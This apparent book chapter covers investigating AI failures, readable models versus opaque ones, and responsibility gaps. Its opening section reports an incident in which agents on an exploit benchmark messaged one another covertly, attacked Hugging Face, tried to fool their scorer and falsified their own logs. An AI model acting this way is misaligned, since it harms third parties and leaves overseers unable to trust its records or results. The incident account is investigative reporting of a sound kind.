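In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specific weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Roughly 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

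OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, study the records on its premises for a total of six days. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, which include the agents' reasoning as they wrote it.

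Agents taking a test broke into a company that held test data, and the records suggest that their main purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to get the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it, and the attack grew out of that effort.

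METR believes OpenAI had not implemented this check, which the agents had apparently inferred from a paper about the test. Hundreds of them therefore attacked a company largely to get past a safeguard that did not exist, and no investigator could have guessed that reason from their actions alone.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the permitted weakness, a flaw they did not intend. According to the records, the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks.

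Many other agents joined in, which impossible tasks do not explain. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but treated it as a way to help their peers. These agents ran on the same fixed weights as agents that never found the board. Text they read while running changed their behaviour, so fixed weights gave OpenAI much less assurance than they might seem to.

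A chain of thought may leave out what influenced an action, but here the investigators could compare it with messages and commands, and with the reasoning of hundreds of other agents. That makes the account of motive fairly convincing. The records had serious weaknesses all the same:

- **Selection.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that cannot show how many agents stayed out of it. The researchers later received 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they took part in the attack.
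- **Timing.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The researchers estimated these and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.
- **Gaps.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To measure the loss, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.
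- **Falsified entries.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but a skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

The falsified entries are a new problem for investigators. MYCIN could not alter its history tree, and a network that classifies photographs cannot change the file where an engineer saves its answers. An agent that can run commands may be able to reach its own log, so the log has to be kept where the agent cannot write. The agents' reasoning was probably the safer record in this case, because they showed no sign of disguising it. In every instance METR saw, the deception was directed at the scorer, not a human reader.

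Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI assistants read most of them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The assistants wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. When one agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the summary, suggested that it might have been too harsh.

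The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that the assistants had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them. AI tools make it feasible to read records on this scale, but somebody still has to check the tools.

Nobody could run the experiment that Anthropic had run on its edited transcript, because about 95% of the agents came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it kept the researchers from changing one message to see whether an agent would still have joined.

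The training that produced these tendencies was also outside the investigation's scope. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the visitors could not pursue this. In July, shortly before this investigation began, METR had described a wider kind. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that wider investigation would also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. A full investigation of that kind might take weeks or months.

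It is uncertain how long such records will remain available. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about the evidence that people use to audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. They concluded that current methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that developers could easily lose, such as reasoning written out in words. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that the experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal activity will replace those that write their reasoning down. If models without written reasoning had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, investigators would still have had the commands and the messages on the board, but not the passages in which individual agents recognised that the attack was wrong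 and joined it anyway.

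## When a readable model can replace an opaque one

A designer can avoid much of the work of figuring out how a model makes decisions by choosing one that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. The alternative is to train an opaque model, then either explain its decisions afterwards or extract a readable model that does the same job. Explanations produced afterwards may not match what the opaque model computed. A readable model needs no separate explanation, but it may be less accurate, and for some tasks nobody knows how to build one.

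### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s Gregory Cooper, Rich Caruana and others compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use such predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

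The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules from the records. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A model that relied on this pattern would predict deaths accurately, but using it to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept asthmatics alive.

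The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Since the network was more accurate than the rules, it could have found dangerous patterns that the rules had missed.

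The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. Logistic regression was less accurate, though, and a less accurate model also sends home some patients who need hospital care.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a more flexible readable model. It has a graph for each of 46 facts, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk score, and ten more graphs for pairs of facts such as age and cancer:

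score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the chance to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the chance to about 30% or higher.

The asthma graph again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can erase or redraw it without changing any other graph. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern, so their fear of undiscovered faults was reasonable.

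Erasing the graph removes the false reassurance but does not supply the correct risk. The records cannot show how many asthmatics would die without intensive care, and it would be unethical to withhold care to find out, so a doctor has to judge how much risk to add. The right repair also depends on who uses the model. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

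The readable model scored 0.857 on these records, compared with 0.849 for the best opaque method tested beside it and 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that it also matched the best networks from the 1990s. However, the network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these records, so the result does not show that a readable model could have closed the larger gap on the other set.

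Caruana and colleagues also built a model of this kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as the best opaque method, but it used 3,956 facts about each patient and contained more than 4,000 graphs. No doctor will read them all, so the program sorts them by how much they affect a patient's predicted risk, and usually fewer than 100 matter. This explains individual predictions well, but a mistake in a graph that seldom matters could easily go unnoticed.

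### Rudin's case against opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that designers rarely have to give up accuracy to make a model readable. The argument applies mainly to tabular data whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, Rudin reports, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the columns carefully.

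Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A learning program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences, and otherwise predicts none. The two models had similar error rates.

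The short list leaves less room for typing errors and is easier to question. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Anyone who thinks a court should not consider a defendant's sex can see that the first rule uses it, and object.

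CORELS learned its rules from data, yet they are as easy to read as MYCIN's. This counts against the idea that people lose control whenever a machine learns its own behaviour. But COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Its designers built it from surveys and expert knowledge, without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if the company published it.

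A credit-scoring competition in 2018 provides a fairer test. The organisers asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of model. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. Reading the results helped the researchers find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

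Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. Limited data is seldom enough to identify one best model. Many different models may fit almost equally well, and if that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible, but it does not guarantee that such a model exists for a particular problem or that anyone can find it.

Finding one can be hard work. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

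share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A three-rule list that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.36, which is better than the 0.40 scored by a ten-rule list that is wrong 30% of the time. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Larger problems can be much harder, and someone who knows the subject still has to choose meaningful columns. Rudin considers this effort small compared with the harm of a flawed decision, and has suggested forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well.

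The argument is much weaker for images, where the columns would be individual pixels. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also argues for readable models, lists image classification on the internet among the low-stakes tasks for which the field developed. Rudin's partial answer for vision is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. The comparisons do determine the answer, but what counts as similar still depends on an ordinary network, so a person can read only the last part of the calculation.

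Nobody has a comparable model for general language. A lender can list the few dozen columns in a loan application, but no such list exists for an assistant that answers questions on any subject. A designer could have a language model fill in the columns from documents and leave the decision to a readable model. An investigator could then check the decision easily, but would have to compare the columns with the documents to see whether the language model had misread anything.

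### Clear models and large mistakes

A readable model helps only if people use what they can see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

The model predicted an apartment's price with a simple sum. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and one version also used six other facts, such as the distance to the subway. Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

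Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made its prediction far too high. We might expect a person who could see how the model calculated the price to notice the error.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the model's workings |
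|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People corrected the large mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning, with no significant difference when they had it |

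People who could see how the two-fact model worked were best at predicting its output. The model was generally more accurate than they were, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box followed that model's.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a short warning removed the disadvantage. Asking people for their own estimate first may help for the same reason, and both remedies take little effort.

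The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they used one type of model on one subject, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The experiments also tested people judging one case after another, whereas Caruana's team found the asthma problem by studying the model before anyone used it on patients. Similarly, when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiment, they could tell from the weight on bathrooms which apartment the model would get wrong.

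### Getting readable programs out of networks

If designers can't build a readable model that is accurate enough, they can try to extract one from a network. In the 1990s researchers did this by turning neurons into rules. Suppose a neuron has three symptoms as inputs, with weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, and a threshold of 3. Any two weights add up to more than 3 and no single weight exceeds it, so the neuron amounts to the rule "at least two of the three". With 40 inputs of varying weight, however, there are about a trillion combinations to consider, and when one layer of such neurons feeds another, the second layer's rules are about the first layer's rules.

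Other methods ignored the weights, collected the network's outputs for many inputs, and fitted a decision tree to them. Rudin's objection to explanations applies here. A tree that agrees with the network 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%. If the tree always agreed, the network would be unnecessary. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, still described rule extraction as fairly primitive and little used.

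Newer approaches work on systems of very different sizes:

| Approach | Systems it has worked on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a network into code | Small networks, whose memory held at most 81 numbers | Training many networks to find the simplest one that can do the task |
| Training a network with few connections | Language models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing, and about a day of a researcher's work for each mechanism |
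| Writing programs that reproduce a model's mistakes | Models with up to about 120 billion weights, on one type of puzzle | A correct program for each puzzle, and 15 attempts by a language model for each mistake |

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automates the conversion of a network into code. MIPS trains a network that reads a list one item at a time and carries a small memory forward. It then simplifies the network's weights and looks for patterns in the memory. In a network that adds binary numbers, the memory always fell into one of four tight clusters, as two yes-or-no values would produce. MIPS determined how each value changed and wrote a short Python program.

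One value was the digit to write down and the other was the digit to carry, as in school arithmetic. To add the binary numbers 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program starts on the right, where 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 1 + 0 plus the carry again gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. The researchers then used a computer to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

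MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. The tasks favoured MIPS because Michaud and colleagues had discarded any that their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS tended to fail when a network's memory was noisy or held continuous quantities instead of whole numbers, and large networks work mostly with continuous quantities.

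Converting a network into code also does not guarantee that people will understand the result. One version of a program for adding the last five numbers in a list began with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and combined them in ways that did not reveal its purpose. Chess players had faced the same problem with Quinlan's decision trees. MIPS had to simplify the network's weights before it could produce a program that plainly stored five numbers and added them.

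In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts had about a sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

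In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One neuron detected any quotation mark and another distinguished the two types. The attention mechanism then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. This whole circuit needed only nine connections. It still worked when the researchers froze the rest of the model at its average values, and the model failed the task when they removed the circuit.

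Another mechanism counted brackets to decide whether a list was inside another list. It averaged over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause a mistake. It did, and the same method also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues found this fault by reading the network, before it had caused any trouble, whereas Pomerleau found his network's dependence on grass only after it swerved at a bridge.

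The researchers chose three simple-looking mechanisms to study closely, yet could explain one of them only in part. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues do not expect such networks ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. This supports the reply to Rudin, since even a deliberate attempt at a readable language model works only on a small scale. Gao and colleagues suggest studying a large model's behaviour on a narrow subject, such as deception, by training a sparse model to imitate that behaviour.

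LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took a different approach that does not use the weights. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, they studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran every candidate and kept those that reproduced the answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

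In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The method found matching programs for 49% of the human errors it examined and for 51% to 63% of the errors made by two language models, depending on the model and how long it reasoned.

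A program that gives the same wrong answer may not be the rule the solver followed. LeGris and colleagues usually found more than one program for each human error they could reproduce. They also tested the method on 148 errors they had created by altering correct programs. The method found a program that reproduced nearly every error, but it recovered the exact alteration only about two-thirds of the time. To choose between two candidate programs, an investigator would have to devise a new puzzle on which the programs give different answers and see which one matches the model's answer.

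## Whether anyone is to blame for an error nobody could foresee

Even if investigators establish why a system went wrong, the people it harmed usually want someone to answer for it. With ordinary products, shared expectations help settle who is responsible. In Matthias's example, a candle's owner is responsible for burning the house down with it, because everybody knows what a lit candle can do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the owner could not have expected that. For a complicated machine, the operating manual sets these expectations. By specifying what the machine will do, the maker gives the operator control over it, and therefore responsibility for it.

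No maker can write such a manual for a machine that will change its behaviour after the sale. Matthias's argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack this knowledge and control over particular things the machines do.
3. Often no human expert can supervise the machine while it runs.
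4. Society will not give these machines up.

He concludes that the machines will go on causing some harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap.

Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. For example, he would blame nobody if a vehicle on Mars fell into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth was steering it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Society pays for such accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will make blameless harms common in offices, hospitals and homes. Compensation would not settle whether anyone is to blame, because a law can make a company pay even when nobody has done anything wrong.

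### The cancer detector

One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. It is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result. A false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, but it can cause a patient great distress and expense.

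Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. The detector misses 1% of the cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy people.

| | Detector reports cancer | Detector reports no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with cancer | 99 | 1 |
| 900 patients without cancer | 90 | 810 |

Nearly half of the 189 cancer reports are wrong. One of these errors concerns a farmer who sells some land to pay for treatment and later learns there was never any cancer.

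If the detector's limits were clearly known beforehand, Matthias would not blame the programmer, who did the best anyone could by making the less dangerous mistake the more likely one. The clinic had no expert who could have noticed the mistake. He thinks society as a whole has decided to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

### Ninety predictable mistakes

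After a proper trial, the detector's maker could predict about 90 false alarms per 1,000 patients, but not which patients would get them. For Matthias, as with the lifts, a statistic that guarantees nothing in a particular case is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

Lauwaert and Oimann reply in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* with the case of a driver who has epilepsy. A few minutes into a journey, the driver has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could neither predict the seizure nor steer during it. Most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot know when it will hit someone, but the kinds of accident it can have are limited and familiar, so the owner should have thought about them.

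Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, makes a similar point about control, using a more exact definition. A person controls whether something happens if there is an order the person can give such that:

- if the person gives the order, it happens in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the person does not give the order, it does not happen in any of them.

Himmelreich has in mind a military commander who sends out an autonomous drone, but the definition also fits the director of the clinic, who can order staff to use the detector. The director controls whether at least one healthy patient gets a false alarm, but not whether the farmer does, because in most similar situations the farmer would get the right result. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that all 900 healthy patients get the right result is 0.9⁹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴¹. Without the order,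 the detector gives no false alarms.

Himmelreich holds that controlling a risk is enough control for responsibility, even without controlling the particular harm. This answers only the control part of Matthias's argument, because Himmelreich leaves aside the question of knowledge. The case of the driver with epilepsy helps with that question, since knowing the risk seems to be enough to make the driver responsible.

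These replies concern the decision to use the machine rather than the mistake itself. The farmer can ask whether anyone tested the detector on local patients, whether the clinic explained how often it was wrong, and whether a second test was available before treatment. If the director handled all of this well, perhaps nobody is to blame for the farmer's loss, but that would be because the risk was worth taking, as when a patient dies from a known complication of a necessary operation. The detector is a poor example of an error nobody could foresee, because its designers foresaw false alarms and accepted them.

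Matthias supports this point in a footnote about the lifts, where he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling them without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. For the farmer, though, how the dangers were advertised may matter most. A company that advertised the 1% of missed cancers but not the 10% of false alarms would have wronged the farmer, even without knowing that the farmer existed.

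Some kinds of error are harder to foresee. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. Suppose a supplier slightly changes the dye used on tissue samples, and the detector starts to treat the new tint as a sign of cancer. Developers have known for years that image networks can rely on irrelevant features, such as the snow that one classifier used to recognise wolves, so the detector's maker should probably have tested different dyes.

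What people should foresee also changes over time. Before Betley and colleagues published their experiments, a developer had little reason to expect that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazi ideology. A developer who trains a model that way today has been warned. The first person harmed by a new kind of failure may have nobody to blame, like the first patient to suffer an unknown side effect of a drug, but people harmed by the same failure later usually have a better case for blaming someone.

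### Weapons that choose their own targets

Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) made the argument about responsibility that has most influenced the debate on autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and has not mistaken them for a threat. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime.

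Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they did not predict or encourage. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** The officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
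- **The machine.** Blame makes sense only if punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because the dead and their families are owed at least that. He therefore concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow sees the responsibility gap as a reason to give up this type.

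The case against blaming the officer depends on what it means for a weapon to choose. Sparrow accepts that if autonomy only means being sometimes unpredictable, the officer is responsible, as he would be if he ordered long-range artillery fire and a shell landed in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks a truly autonomous weapon is different because it could do something other than what its orders require, but he admits that what "could" means here remains somewhat mysterious. Lauwaert and Oimann's comparison with child soldiers makes this difference look less important. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would blame the officer, although the child made the choice.

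The cancer detector does not choose anything in Sparrow's stronger sense. It is unpredictable the way artillery is, so by his reasoning, the people who decided to use it are responsible for its mistakes.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another way to fill the gap. A person of sufficiently high standing could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The head of a health service could do the same for the detector, and the farmer would then know whom to confront. The promise might also make the signer more careful. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, and a signer with no power to test or withdraw the detector would be little more than a scapegoat.

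### Whether a person could have stepped in

Matthias calls having an expert check every diagnosis a trivial safeguard, because the detector is meant for places that have no expert and would be unnecessary if every machine could have one.

But an expert can help without checking everything. In the example, the detector reports cancer in 189 of the 1,000 patients. If the clinic sent only those patients' samples to a pathologist in a distant city, the pathologist would examine 81% fewer samples and could still catch most of the 90 false alarms before treatment began. The pathologist would not see the sample from the one patient whose cancer the detector missed. The clinic can do this because a tissue sample can usually wait a few days.

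Matthias has a stronger case when a decision must be fast or has too many variables for a person to handle, as in controlling sixteen lifts or a nuclear power station. Sparrow expects the same problem in war, and adds that an enemy can jam or destroy the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will be under pressure to copy them. Even a pilot who makes the final decision to fire may depend on a computer to label an approaching aircraft as friend or foe.

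Wood and Rebera point out that putting a person in charge does not guarantee that the person can step in. No human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency share trading, and people who do have time may defer to the machine. A supervisor with no real chance of preventing a mistake should not be blamed for it.

Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that operate with no human involvement, but thinks some that a person supervises may be acceptable under strict conditions. He treats the lack of supervision as a reason not to use a machine, whereas Matthias treats it as a reason nobody is responsible once people are using it.

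He may well be right that society will not give up learning machines as a whole, since few people would want to abandon automated medical diagnosis. But a health service can still reject this detector, or allow it only with a second test. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about what it does. If they can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous, using it may be negligent.

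Refusing to use a machine can also do harm. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian deaths may also be morally compromised. If the clinic has no detector and no pathologist, some of its 100 cancer patients may die for lack of a diagnosis. Someone therefore has to answer for the decision either way, and "society as a whole" is too vague an answer when a particular ministry or hospital board approved the purchase.

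### Accountability for ordinary programs

Matthias's argument suggests that responsibility was clear while people wrote programs line by line, because every error was the programmer's. In 1996, eight years before his paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already warned that computers were making people less accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returns to the four barriers Nissenbaum identified and applies them to machine learning:

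- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software and so shrug off the blame for them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights of owners over their software but avoid paying for the harm it does.

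None of these requires a machine that learns. Nissenbaum discussed the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine involved in deaths and injuries at six sites in the 1980s. People had written its program, but it was still not obvious who should answer for the harm.

Machine learning can make each barrier worse. The farmer's diagnosis may depend on the doctors who labelled the training images, the company that trained the network, another company that supplied the microscope, and the officials who approved the purchase. The maker can call the false alarm a normal statistical error, much as programmers have long treated bugs as normal, and the clinic can say the computer made the diagnosis.

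Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish the problem of many hands from Matthias's gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Belgium in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was badly designed. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Good records can help with that, but they cannot identify someone to blame when nobody did anything wrong.

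Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits the farmer's case if the company hid the false alarms, the ministry failed to ask about them and the clinic did not offer a second test. All three would then be responsible, even if each could point to the others' failures. The argument is less convincing if all three acted carefully.

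Daniel Tigard (2020) also denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. Blame is only one part of that process. The farmer may reasonably demand an explanation or an apology from the clinic without believing anyone there is a bad person or acted carelessly.

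In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the dispute to an older one in philosophy. Some philosophers think it is right to blame a person only if they are already responsible, as a matter of fact. Others think that our practices of blaming and resenting help to determine what responsibility is. More facts about the detector would not settle which view is right. On the first view, a harm that nobody had enough knowledge or control to be responsible for leaves a responsibility gap, however people feel about it. On the second, we can ask whether our practices of blaming and resenting should change.

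### Opacity as a choice

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that developers who call their systems impossible to understand excuse themselves too easily. In his view, describing a system's effects as unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". He argues that somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose and must have had reasons. Even if nobody can interpret the weights, an investigator can examine those reasons, including what the requirements were, which alternatives the developers rejected and how they tested the system.

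Kroll regards poor records as a choice too. If the detector's maker has not kept the farmer's image and the version of the network that classified it, nobody can repeat the diagnosis. Kroll argues that because computers are deterministic, engineers can make any system reproducible, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice. This is right in principle, though exact replays of large modern systems can be expensive. A replay would also confirm only that the network gives the same answer again, without explaining why it classified the farmer's cells as it did.

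Kroll uses medicine as a model for assigning blame without perfect foresight. Doctors cannot predict how every patient will respond, but we still expect them to meet a standard of care. A mistake is malpractice only if a more responsible way of acting would have avoided the harm. This standard works well for the detector, since the farmer does not have to prove that anyone could have predicted that particular false alarm.

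The weakness is that somebody has to set the standard. Kroll admitted in 2018 that almost nobody had worked out how responsibly software must behave. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had proposed in 2016 that the accepted failure rate should be as low as is technically feasible, and that nobody is to blame for the failures that remain. They compare these failures to the occasional collapse of a bridge despite every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this standard leaves too much to engineers. The detector's makers may sincerely believe that 10% is the best possible rate of false alarms, while patients would prefer a slower process with fewer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as reasonable medical care.

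### Which gaps an explanation would narrow

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps. The gap he identified concerns culpability, which is blame for doing wrong. The second concerns moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, and the third concerns public accountability, the same duty owed by officials to the public. The fourth concerns active responsibility, which concerns future conduct and includes the duty to prevent harm.

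| Gap | How it could arise with the detector | What a better explanation of the diagnosis would do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | The farmer suffers an avoidable harm, but everyone involved has a good excuse | Little for the farmer, though it may remove the excuse next time |
| Moral accountability | A doctor cannot tell the farmer why the detector reported cancer | A lot, if the explanation is faithful and the doctor understands it |
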